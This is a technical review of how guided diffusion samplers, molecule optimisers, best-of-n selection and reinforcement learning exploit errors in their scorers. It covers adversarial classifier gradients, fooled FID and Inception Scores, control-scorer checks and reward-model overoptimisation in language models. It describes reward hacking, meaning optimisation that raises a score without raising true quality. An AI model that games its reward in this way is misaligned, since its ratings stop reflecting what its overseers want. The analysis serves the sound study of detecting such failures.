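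A classifier trained on noisy images learns this average when $\lambda=1$ and $r=\log p(y|x)$, because $p(y|x_t)$ is the average of $p(y|x_0)$. Dhariwal and Nichol's method is therefore exact at a guidance scale of 1, apart from the networks' errors. At other scales $s$, the sampler would need the average of $p(y|x_0)^s$, but the method uses $p(y|x_t)^s$, which is different. Its samples therefore only approximately follow the target density $p(x)\,p(y|x)^s$.

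For a scorer trained on finished images, computing the average would require generating many complete images at every step. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) cites proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic scores, so a fast method that is always exact is very unlikely to exist. Practical systems replace the average with something that takes less computation.

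### Clean-trained scorers on noisy images

The simplest replacement is to apply the scorer directly to the noisy image. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) tested this on artificial 64×64 images of four kinds of sports ball. A classifier trained on clean images got 99.2% of clean images right but only 26.65% of noisy ones, where guessing gets 25%. A classifier trained on noisy images got 64.1% of the noisy ones right, although the noisiest third show no visible structure.

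They then guided a diffusion model with each classifier and compared the direction of every guidance step with the one before. With the noise-trained classifier, consecutive steps pointed in similar directions. With the clean-trained one, they were nearly at right angles for most of the process, as random directions would be in a space with so many dimensions. The clean-trained classifier assigned only 15.63% of its own guided samples to the requested class. This is a failure of guidance but not exploitation, since the score never rose.

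A common remedy is to have the generator guess the finished image first, and to rate that guess. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

With this one-step estimate, the clean-trained classifier accepted 39.06% of the samples it guided. Vaeth and colleagues also tried Adam, a standard optimisation method that smooths and rescales successive gradients. Adam alone changed nothing, but combining it with the one-step estimate raised the acceptance rate to 85.94% and cut the FID from 126.5 to 24.3. The same combination lowered the noise-trained classifier's acceptance rate from 96.88% to 78.13%. Each result is based on only 64 images, and the classifier that guided the samples also judged them.

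A follow-up, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured the instability more carefully. They mixed an image with the same noise at two neighbouring noise levels and computed

$$S=\frac{\|\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|},$$

which is how much the classifier's gradient changes per unit of change in the image. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, the clean-trained classifier fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise levels, and its gradient was much less stable than that of a noise-trained one. The one-step estimate restored high accuracy, but it closed only part of the gap in stability.

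To close the rest, they replaced each guidance gradient $g_t$ by a moving average,

$$\nu_t=0.99\,\nu_{\text{previous}}+0.01\,g_t,$$

which draws on roughly the last hundred steps. The average starts at zero, so guidance also stays weak at the beginning, when the image is almost pure noise. On CelebA this gave an FID of 13.9 against real faces of the requested class, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any scale they tried. With no remedy at all, the clean-trained classifier pushed the process so far off course that it produced no usable samples.

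Vaeth and colleagues also applied their method to a ready-made diffusion model for larger faces. The guiding classifier classified over 99% of the results as the requested class, "female", and the FID for that class improved by 7.52. Yet they report that the male faces changed only slightly, toward features that the classifier associates with women, so some exploitation may have remained. A moving average cancels changes between steps, but it does not remove a spurious slope that always points the same way, like the one along $x_2$.

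### Rating a one-step estimate

The one-step estimate also introduces its own error, which *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang et al., 2024) analyses. The estimate is the average of all the finished images that the noisy image $x_t$ could become. The method therefore rates the average image, whereas exact guidance averages the ratings of the individual images. If the noisy image could become a bird facing left or a bird facing right, the average is a blur of the two, and the blur's rating is a poor guide to how either bird would be rated.

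With a Gaussian generator and a linear scorer, the swap does no harm because the two versions have the same gradient. The generator's knowledge affects the gradient when the sampler backpropagates through the denoising network, whose output barely changes when its input moves along $x_2$. In the example above, when image and noise are mixed in equal parts, this shrinks the slope along $x_2$ by a factor of about 50 relative to $x_1$. With nine parts image to one part noise, the factor is only about 2, so the protection at each step is weakest near the end of sampling.

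Real scorers are far from linear, and the swap then removes a useful kind of smoothing. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss $\ell$ never exceeds $C$, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes by at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of distance, however jagged $\ell$ itself is. They use this to explain why noise-trained classifiers give better guidance than clean-trained ones.

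For large images the bound is too loose to explain much. With $C=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, it limits the slope of the loss to 1.6. But changing all 150,528 colour values of an image by 1/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1) moves the image a distance of 1.5, so the bound would let the loss change by 2.4, more than its entire range. The experiment is better evidence. It started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch" without a generator. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced something that resembled the bird, but those of a ResNet-50 trained on clean images did not.

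They also guided an ImageNet diffusion model toward "indigo bird" with the clean-trained ResNet-50, recording the classifier's loss at every step. For reference, they measured the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. In one run the guidance worked. In another it failed, yet the loss still fell to a low level, so the guidance exploited the classifier even though the diffusion model took part in every step. Another theorem in the paper shows why a low loss is weak evidence of success. Under certain smoothness assumptions, each guidance step reduces the loss of the one-step estimate, whether or not the image is improving.

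Their remedy, random augmentation, applies several random changes $T$ to the estimate, such as shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting out a patch, and averages the gradients:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(T(\hat x_0)),y\big).$$

A bird that has moved a few pixels is still a bird, but a faint adversarial pattern often depends on the exact position of every pixel, so its contributions tend to cancel when gradients are averaged over randomly changed copies of the image. Averaging over copies with added noise would also work in theory, but it would need an impractical number of them. With ten random changes, the ResNet-50's gradients began to show the bird's colour and shape.

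Shen and colleagues combined augmentation with a better rule for setting the size of each step and compared the result with four earlier methods. For text guidance on ImageNet, they steered with one version of CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text, and measured the results with a larger version. Their method scored 27.7, and the others scored between 24.3 and 25.9. On faces guided by sketches, their method had an FID of 41.3 (lower is better), and the best of the others had 47.2. These comparisons do not separate the effect of augmentation from that of the step rule.

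The paper concedes that adversarial gradients cannot be removed completely without further training. Augmentation probably helps least against weaknesses that many networks share, because in Crawford and colleagues' experiments, flips, crops and rotations undid very few of the ordinary adversarial examples.

### Too much guidance from a correct score

Dandapanthula and Boffi studied a case that can show whether samples go wrong even without a bad scorer. The generator is Gaussian, with variance $v$ in some direction, and the score is $-\|x-a\|^2$, the negative squared distance from a target point $a$. This score has no hidden weakness, so any fault in the samples is sampler error.

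They analysed another common replacement for the exact average, which draws $k$ possible finished images $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(k)}$ from the current noisy one and uses

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{\lambda r(x^{(i)})}.$$

Each draw is costly, so $k$ is usually small, often 1. Exact guidance moves the average sample a fraction

$$\frac{2\lambda v}{1+2\lambda v}$$

of the way from the generator's mean to the target, and leaves a variance of $v/(1+2\lambda v)$. With one draw per step, the fraction is

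$$\sqrt{\pi\lambda v}\;e^{-\lambda v}\,\mathrm{erfi}\big(\sqrt{\lambda v}\big)$$

and the remaining variance is $v\,e^{-2\lambda v}$. Here $\mathrm{erfi}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{u^2}du$.

| $\lambda v$ | Fraction moved, exact | Fraction moved, one draw | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 33% | 14% |
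| 5 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 9% | under 0.01% |

Weak guidance is almost right, but at $\lambda v=1$ the average sample already overshoots the target, and at $\lambda v=5$ the samples are nearly identical.

One-draw guidance is too strong because it weights the possible outcomes differently from the exact average. With one draw, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the guidance is just the gradient of $\lambda r$ at that draw. Over many steps, this weights each possible outcome by its probability alone. The exact average also weights each outcome by $e^{\lambda r}$, so outcomes already close to the target count most, and these need little further push. In this Gaussian case, one-draw guidance is too strong by a factor of exactly $1+2\lambda v_t$, where $v_t$ is the variance of the finished images that are still possible at that step. Rating the one-step estimate gives the same guidance here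 because the gradient of a quadratic score is linear, so the table also applies to that shortcut.

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking. It differs from the exploitation described so far because the score is correct and the samples are closer to the target. But the score does not measure variety or resemblance to the generator's training data, and the samples lose both.

More draws help, but slowly. Rare outcomes with very high scores dominate the exact average, and a small sample usually misses them. The most extreme of $k$ Gaussian draws typically lies about $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.0 for 8 draws and 4.1 for 4,096. Correspondingly, the paper proves that going from one draw to $k$ moves the final samples by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$, and concludes that exponentially many draws are needed. This conclusion follows when the one-draw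 samples are far from the right place, but the theorem does not rule out that a handful of draws could help when the gap is small.

Since the factor is known in the Gaussian case, one can divide by it. Let $s$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. Their damping schedule replaces $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda_s=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda v_s},\qquad v_s=\frac{v(1-s)^2}{(1-s)^2+s^2v}.$$

With $\lambda=v=1$, guidance starts at a third of full strength, reaches half strength midway and full strength at the end. This recovers the exact tilt when the variance is the same in all directions, and it requires no extra computation. For real images nobody knows the right $v$, so the user tunes it by trial and error.

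Lowering $\lambda$ throughout is a cruder fix. Reducing it from 1 to 0.44 would correct the average but leave 41% of the variance, whereas the exact tilt leaves 33%. The right reduction also depends on the variance in each direction.

They tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using some scores simple enough to check by eye. One score was the average amount by which blue exceeds red and green. For a scene with an artist and candles, undamped guidance produced a flat blue picture without the artist or the candles, while damped guidance produced a very blue picture that included both. Another score rewarded brightness inside a circle at the top right, and undamped guidance removed a welder from the scene to make room for light. With the preference scorer ImageReward, undamped guidance left out the brush an archaeologist was supposed to be holding, and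 damping restored it.

The pictures are persuasive, but there are only four per setting. No one can compute the exact tilt for FLUX, so it is unknown whether the exact tilt at that strength would have kept the welder. The implementation also rescales every guidance gradient to the same length and applies guidance at only five steps, so it matches the formulas only approximately.

### Choosing between different kinds of image

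Damping corrects how far samples move within one group of similar images. Getting the sampler to choose the right group is a separate problem. Dandapanthula and Boffi illustrate it with a generator that produces two well-separated groups equally often, and a score that is lower by $R$ everywhere in the wrong group. The exact tilt would pick the right group with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda R}},$$

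or 99.3% when $\lambda R=5$. Guidance with any number of draws picks it 50% of the time. The score is flat within each group, so its gradient is zero and the sampler gets no signal. Best-of-n selection, which needs no gradient, fails only if all $n$ samples land in the wrong group, so it succeeds with probability $1-2^{-n}$, which is 99.6% for $n=8$. Their simulations agreed closely with these figures.

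A perfectly flat score is an extreme case. With a smooth score, guidance does shift some samples toward the better group, but it still falls well short of the exact tilt. On a two-dimensional checkerboard with a smooth score that peaks at one point, the total variance was 0.46 under the exact tilt, 1.93 under guidance with one draw, and 1.40 under guidance with eight draws. The variance was higher under guidance because many samples stayed in distant squares.

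In image generation, the starting noise can settle early on whether, for example, a neon sign will be legible. In one test, FLUX was prompted for a diner with a sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and a vision-language model serving as the scorer was asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table shows the average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | Single image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
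|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one draw | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight draws | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Guidance with one draw lowered the score it was supposed to raise. Selecting from 16 unguided images did about as well as anything else, since the differences in the last column are within the margin of error. But selection can also exploit a scorer, and these figures are the scorer's own ratings.

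### Realistic images that the scorer gets wrong

Better sampling cannot correct a scorer's mistakes about realistic images. If a scorer rates one such image a point too high, sampling exactly from the tilted distribution at $\lambda=5$ makes that image $e^5$, or about 148, times as common as it should be relative to correctly scored images. The generator does not counteract this error, because the image looks like its training data.

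Augustin and colleagues found many mistakes of this kind by searching for images on which two classifiers disagree. One was CLIP, which classified each picture by comparing it with the names of the ImageNet classes. It labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". Real photographs with the same content produced the same errors, and CLIP mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. In another experiment, they strengthened a feature that an ImageNet classifier associates with great white sharks. Only the surface of the water changed, but the classifier then labelled pictures of a fireboat and an alligator "great white shark".

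*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) had already argued that a diffusion model can draw realistic members of one class that a classifier assigns to another. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) suggests why guidance with an ordinary classifier tends to produce such images. The generator pulls the sample toward realistic images, while the classifier pushes it toward the nearest region that it assigns to the requested class. Small regions of images that the classifier mislabels often lie right beside realistic ones, and a sample that settles there scores well with both networks. This hypothesis fits the failed indigo bird, although the paper does not test it directly.

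Collins and colleagues measured how widely other classifiers share such errors. They used a ResNet-50's gradients to generate images meant to look like one class but be classified by that network as a similar, wrong class. The ResNet-50 misclassified 99.3% of them. Eight other networks, whose gradients were not used, misclassified between 45.3% and 72.1%, compared with 2.9% to 10.9% of a set of ordinary photographs. Two of the eight had been through adversarial training, but their error rates of 65.3% and 66.8% were no better than those of most of the others. These rates count every answer that differs from the intended class, so they include any images that are ambiguous or badly drawn. In one setting with a different guiding network, Collins and colleagues say that visible flaws in the images inflated the rate.

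## How can one tell a better sample from one that fools the scorer?

Even a network that played no part in guiding the samples is an imperfect check on them, because it may make the same mistakes as the network that did. Eight extra classifiers did so on 45% to 72% of the images that Collins and colleagues generated. FID and the Inception Score have this problem because both rely on Inception, a network trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the classifiers that guide ImageNet generators.

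Ho and Salimans used this to object to classifier guidance. They wrote that it may do well on the two metrics "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers". The guidance gradient comes from a different network than Inception, so the objection holds only if patterns that fool one network also fool the other. Crawford and colleagues' experiments make this plausible for changes as large as those in guidance.

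### Fooling FID and the Inception Score

Barratt and Sharma (2018) showed in *A Note on the Inception Score* how far the score can rise without any improvement in the images. With 1,000 classes, the maximum score is 1,000, reached when the Inception classifier is certain about every image and predicts every class equally often.

One experiment started from random pixels, took each class in turn as the target, and followed the sign of Inception's gradient for 100 small steps. The resulting images had an Inception Score of 986, when the best published scores were around 10. When the experiment started from the output of a generator trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the score reached 900, and the images looked no more natural than before.

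Even a perfect classifier would not fix the Inception Score. Barratt and Sharma give an example with one-dimensional data from two overlapping classes, centred at −1 and +1. The best possible classifier is most certain about points far from both centres, so a generator that outputs only huge negative and positive numbers gets the top score, above the real data. Guidance has a similar effect. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance pushes each class further from the others. Guidance can therefore raise the Inception Score without any adversarial pattern, just by making the images easier to classify.

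FID can be fooled too. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, paired each ImageNet photograph with an image of random noise and adjusted the noise until Inception's inner activations were close to those for the photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05, better than any guided generator discussed so far. When they changed real photographs by at most 0.01 per colour value, too little to notice, the FID rose to 7,929.

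Both of these papers attacked Inception directly, which no guided sampler does. They prove that a good FID can be worthless, but not that any published FID is. Two papers from 2026 are closer to ordinary practice because they study generators trained on the metric itself. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that this training consistently improves how the images look, but that generators trained to match the features of more modern networks looked better and often had a worse FID. The best generators already beat real validation photographs on FID, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

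*AdvFD* (2026) describes a single noise pattern, optimised only to lower the FID, that added clearly visible artefacts to images but improved their FID from 3.31 to 2.56. During training on FID, the metric could also keep improving while the images' similarity to real ones, measured using features from another network such as CLIP, stagnated or got worse. The paper calls this "Fréchet hacking".

### Does classifier-free guidance escape the objection?

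Ho and Salimans answered their own objection by removing the classifier. If classifier-free guidance produces the same gains in FID and Inception Score, those gains don't require an attack on a classifier. They tested this on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. Here $w$ is the guidance strength, and $w=0$ means no guidance.

| $w$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
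| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

Classifier-free guidance reaches a best FID of 2.43, which beats the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol got with classifier guidance at the same image size, although the two diffusion models were trained differently. At $w=4$, its Inception Score is far above the 250.74 that Alfarra and colleagues measured on real ImageNet photographs at a higher resolution, but its FID is about three times worse than with no guidance. The Inception Score is therefore not a good guide to quality, even when the guidance uses no classifier.

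Ho and Salimans also argue that their sampling steps could not be an attack, because the steps are not the gradient of any classifier. A gradient gives the slope of some function, so the changes in height along any closed loop must add up to zero. The outputs of an unconstrained network generally don't meet this condition.

This part of the argument is weak. If the network's predictions with and without the label were exact, their difference would be the gradient of the classifier that Bayes' theorem derives from the generator. The argument therefore implies that better training would make the method more like an attack, which can't be right. A better reason to think the method harmless comes from Srinivas and colleagues, who showed that the gradient of the optimal classifier lies along the data manifold. A classifier derived from an accurate generator should therefore have few spurious slopes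 to exploit.

The experiment also leaves open whether classifier guidance gets part of its good FID by attacking Inception. To find out, one can adjust both methods until their FIDs match and then compare the images by another measure. Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023) did this at 256×256 pixels in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*. They measured how accurately several off-the-shelf classifiers, none of them used in the guidance, recognised the requested class, and averaged the results.

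The classifiers recognised 87.14% of the images made with classifier-free guidance and 83.31% of those made with an improved version of classifier guidance, although the two methods had almost the same FID (3.95 and 3.96). Two forms of classifier guidance also had similar FIDs, 4.58 for the ordinary form and 4.56 for one that also follows the gradients of related classes in early steps. The classifiers recognised 79.65% of the images from the ordinary form and 85.04% from the other, a difference of more than five percentage points.

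The four-point gap between the first two methods is what one would expect if Ho and Salimans' suspicion were partly right. The gap may understate the problem, because the extra classifiers also learned from ImageNet, and adversarial patterns that fool them too count as successes. But Dinh and colleagues give no figure for real photographs. An unusual but good picture of a leopard also lowers the average, so some of the gap may come from one method producing more varied images than the other.

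### Guidance with a robust classifier

Kawar and colleagues responded to the same suspicion by keeping classifier guidance but replacing the classifier with a robust one, whose gradients tend to show recognisable features of the class. They could not use an ordinary robust classifier, because a guidance classifier has to work on noisy images.

They therefore trained a new classifier adversarially, with the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol's. They added noise at a random level to each training image, then ran PGD on the noisy image for at most seven steps. The attack could move the image a total distance of 0.5, or about 0.002 per colour value if spread evenly.

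The attack stopped as soon as the classifier was wrong. Otherwise, heavy noise and a full attack together could overwhelm the classifier early in training. Because the classifier already gets most images wrong at first, it trains mostly on images the attack hasn't changed, and the attacks become harder as it improves.

Kawar and colleagues then guided a ready-made diffusion model with each classifier, using the guidance scale that worked best for it (1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one). They generated 50,000 128×128-pixel images per method, 50 for each ImageNet class.

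| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with the ordinary classifier accounts for 2.94 points of the 3.06-point improvement in FID. The robust classifier adds only 0.12, while raising precision and lowering recall. Raising the guidance scale of an ordinary classifier has the same effect on precision and recall, so the two methods may just balance realism and variety slightly differently.

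However, the small gap does not show that the ordinary classifier's gradients were fine. If its samples partly fool Inception, its FID of 2.97 is too low, and a fair comparison would favour the robust classifier by more. Kawar and colleagues' claim that robust gradients cannot be adversarial to the metrics in this way is too strong. Santurkar and colleagues generated images with a robust classifier alone, and these images beat BigGAN's Inception Score despite a much worse FID.

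For better evidence of visual quality, Kawar and colleagues ran a survey. They drew 200 class labels at random and made two images for each from the same random seed, one with the robust classifier and one with the ordinary one. Participants saw the label and the two images in random order, and either chose the image that was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description" or answered that the two were the same. Between 19 and 36 people rated each pair, giving 5,018 answers in total. Of these, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one, which leaves 27.2% for "same".

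Most raters who chose a side preferred the robust classifier's image in 123 pairs (61.5%) and the ordinary classifier's image in 63 (31.5%). This split would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. But the preference was often mild. If a win requires 80% of the raters who chose a side, the robust classifier wins 21.5% of the pairs, the ordinary one wins 8.5%, and the other 70% have no winner.

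So the robust classifier probably gives better-looking images, by more than the FID gap suggests. The survey gives less evidence of why. One question covered both realism and fit to the label, so the answers do not show whether raters rejected an image because it looked unrealistic or because it showed the wrong thing. The survey also did not compare the raters' choices with the ordinary classifier's ratings, so it cannot show whether people rejected images that the classifier rated highly, which would be a sign of exploitation.

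### Control scorers for molecules

Drug design has a more direct test. Chemists use generative models to propose molecules, and a scorer trained on laboratory measurements predicts which ones will act on a target protein. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) investigated how such systems go wrong. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) repeated its experiment and gives the fullest account of it among this report's sources.

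The experiment used control scorers, which predict the same property as the optimised scorer but take no part in the optimisation. Renz and colleagues took measurements for three proteins (EGFR, DRD2 and JAK2) from a public database and split each dataset at random into two halves, with the same share of active molecules in both. They then trained three scorers:

- The optimised scorer learned from the first half, and the generator tried to maximise its rating.
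- The model control learned from the same half, but with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Each scorer was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote on whether a molecule is active. The score is the share of trees that vote yes. The three forests were about equally accurate, and chemists would normally treat them as interchangeable.

During optimisation, the optimised score kept rising, while both control scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. This happened with three quite different methods of generating molecules.

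If the optimised scorer rates a molecule highly and the model control does not, the high rating depends on the random seed, for example on slopes left over from a neural network's random starting weights. If the data control disagrees, the cause can also be a pattern found in only one half of the data. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting both kinds of bias. They recommended stopping the optimisation once the control scores stop rising, although this requires setting aside part of the data to train a control.

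### Did the scorers disagree from the start?

Langevin and colleagues objected that this conclusion depends on the unchecked assumption that the three scorers agree about high-scoring molecules before any optimisation. If they don't, a gap will appear even if the generator exploits nothing peculiar to optimised molecules.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the optimised scorer and a control both equal the true quality $q$ plus an error of their own:

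$$r=q+e_1,\qquad r_c=q+e_2,$$

where $q$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now pick out ordinary molecules for which $r=3$. Half of the variance of $r$ is error, so on average half of that high score is too, and the expected control score is only 1.5. The gap of 1.5 comes purely from selecting on a noisy score.

To measure this effect, Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before training any of the scorers. Few of these molecules had high scores, so they expanded the held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants. The variants did not need laboratory measurements because the test only compares the scorers with one another. For the molecules that the optimised scorer rated highest, the two scorers' ratings, from the optimised scorer and the data control, differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, the optimised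 scorer's highest scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the data control's scores for the same molecules were below 0.2.

They estimated what control scores to expect during optimisation. They divided the range of optimised scores into 25 bands and, for each generated molecule, drew ten control scores at random from the held-out molecules in the same band. They used all these draws to compute an interval containing 95% of the expected scores. The control scores observed during optimisation did not fall below this interval, so prior disagreement might explain the whole divergence.

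In a second test, they built two tasks on which the scorers agreed from the start. One used 173 related molecules tested on another protein, ALDH1, split so that the two halves contained very similar molecules. The other reused the JAK2 data, but with more trees in each forest and at least three molecules at the end of every branch, which discourages a tree from memorising single examples. They also started the generators from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random part of the database. On these tasks, the large gap between optimised and control scores did not appear.

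The objection is good, and the original experiment needed this baseline. The datasets were also tiny. The EGFR set had only 40 active molecules, so each forest was trained on about 20 of them, and unsurprisingly their predictions differed. But Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their reply does not rule out further exploitation by the generators.

The interval test is lenient because the curves are averages over many molecules, while the interval describes where individual molecules fall. An average could drop well below its expected value and still lie inside the interval. In the ALDH1 task, splitting pairs of very similar molecules between the two halves of the data makes the scorers agree, but it also makes the data control less independent, because the control will tend to share the optimised scorer's errors. The starting molecules also changed, so the tests do not isolate the effect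 of prior agreement.

What counts as failure is also disputed. Langevin and colleagues attribute the problem to the scorers and find the generators mostly not at fault. In the simple model, though, the score rises by 3 and the quality by only 1.5, which is exploitation as defined here, whichever part of the system is at fault. The gap is the scorer error from the previous section. The remedy depends on whether the problem existed before optimisation. If the scorers already disagreed, the user needs better data or a better scorer, whereas if the gap appears only under optimisation, the search has reached samples on which the scorer no longer works.

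### What a sound check needs

The first requirement is a control scorer trained on independent data. A control that differs only in its random seed will miss any error that comes from the data. So will one with a different architecture if it's trained on the same data, as with the ImageNet classifiers in Dinh and colleagues' test. The comparison with CLIP in *AdvFD* is better in this respect, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures rather than ImageNet's labels.

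*Predicting and generating antibiotics against future pathogens with ApexOracle* (2025) similarly uses one set of predictors to steer its generator and another only to report the final properties. The first set is trained on noisy molecules and the second on clean ones. This prevents the generator from exploiting the reporting predictors directly, but the two sets could still share errors if they learned from the same laboratory measurements.

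The control score also must not be used for any choice that affects the samples. Barratt and Sharma warn that using the Inception Score to decide when to stop training, or which model to keep, indirectly optimises it. The same applies to Renz and colleagues' stopping rule, which uses a control score to decide when to stop, so an unbiased final check needs a different control score.

The second requirement is a baseline for prior disagreement. Langevin and colleagues' comparison can be turned into a single number. On ordinary samples that neither scorer trained on, estimate the average control score at each level $s$ of the optimised score:

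$$b(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_c(x)\mid r(x)=s\big].$$

Then compute the average shortfall on the optimised samples,

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\text{optimised}}\big[b(r(x))-r_c(x)\big].$$

In the simple model, $b(3)=1.5$. If optimised samples with a score of 3 have an average control score of 1.4, then $\Delta=0.1$, and prior disagreement explains nearly all of the gap between the two scores. If the average is 0.4, then $\Delta=1.1$, and optimisation has had an effect that ordinary selection does not. Even $\Delta=0$ would not mean the scorer is reliable, because half of the gain would still be error.

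The baseline $b$ is hard to estimate at extreme scores because few ordinary samples reach them. If scores are Gaussian, about one ordinary sample in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, but only one in 3.5 million scores more than five above. Strongly guided samples may score so high that there are no ordinary samples to compare them with, in which case $b$ is a guess.

The third requirement is human judgement or a direct measurement of the property. In Langevin and colleagues' second test, the scorers agreed, but some of the molecules were still useless to a chemist because they had long chains of sulphur atoms or many repeats of the same ring. All the scorers used the same kind of chemical fingerprint as input, so comparing their scores could not reveal what the fingerprint leaves out.

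For drugs, the measurement that matters is a laboratory test. In a summary of *molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations*, the drug-design company Iktos (2023) says that generated molecules often turn out inactive after synthesis, mostly because optimising the predicted scores too hard makes the real scores stagnate or fall. The simple model of prior disagreement can't explain a fall, because in that model the expected quality always rises with the score.

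For images, blind comparisons like those of Kawar and colleagues are the nearest equivalent. They work best when raters answer separate questions about realism and fit to the prompt, and when the pairs include the images that the scorer rates highest. A rater who sees one pair at a time cannot notice that a generator keeps producing the same dog, so variety must be measured separately over the whole set.

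## Does it also happen without gradients, and in text?

Best-of-$n$ selection keeps the highest-rated of $n$ ordinary samples and never uses the scorer's gradient. Even so, the winner tends to be a sample that the scorer overrates, and with enough candidates the winner's quality can fall while its rating keeps rising. Reinforcement learning also needs only ratings, and both methods work on text and images.

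### Picking the best of n

Imagine ranking everything the generator might produce for a prompt by its rating, and let $u$ be the share of this output that rates below a given sample. For a single random sample, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ samples has to beat $n-1$ others, which gives $u$ the density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base generator is the average logarithm of that density:

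$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.84 for $n=16$ and 5.91 for $n=1{,}000$. The formula is exact only if no single output is likely enough to turn up twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper bound. For instance, if a language model has two equally likely replies to a prompt, selection can move its output distribution at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, from the original, however large $n$ is.

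The density also never exceeds $n$, so best-of-16 makes any output at most 16 times as common. A good generator almost never produces images with off-manifold patterns, so they stay practically absent after selection. Selection therefore mostly exploits the scorer's errors on ordinary output.

In the earlier model $r=q+e$, where on average half of a high rating is error, the highest-rated of 16 samples has an average rating of 2.50, and quality keeps rising with the number of samples $n$. This changes if the scorer also makes rare, gross mistakes. Suppose one sample in 1,000 has only average quality ($q=0$) but gets a rating of 10, far above the rest.

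| Candidates | Average rating of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 2.62 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 8.01 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The chance of drawing at least one overrated sample is 1.6% with 16 candidates and 63% with 1,000. Mistakes this rare would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives general conditions under which stronger selection must eventually lower quality, and proposes tuning the selection strength to stop near the peak. Finding the peak requires at least some measurements of true quality. Best-of-n can still be useful at moderate $n$. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's experiments, it corrected guided sampling's failure to choose between different kinds of image.

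### A large scorer in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring how quality changes under optimisation takes a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a "gold" scorer, a 6-billion-parameter preference scorer whose ratings they defined as the truth. The gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of replies from a language model. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised against the smaller scorers and tracked how the gold rating changed.

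They used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In its simplest form, training follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

which contains the gradient of the generator's log-probability but only the value of the scorer's rating. Unlike best-of-n, this can repeat many times, so a reply that was once extremely rare can become the normal one.

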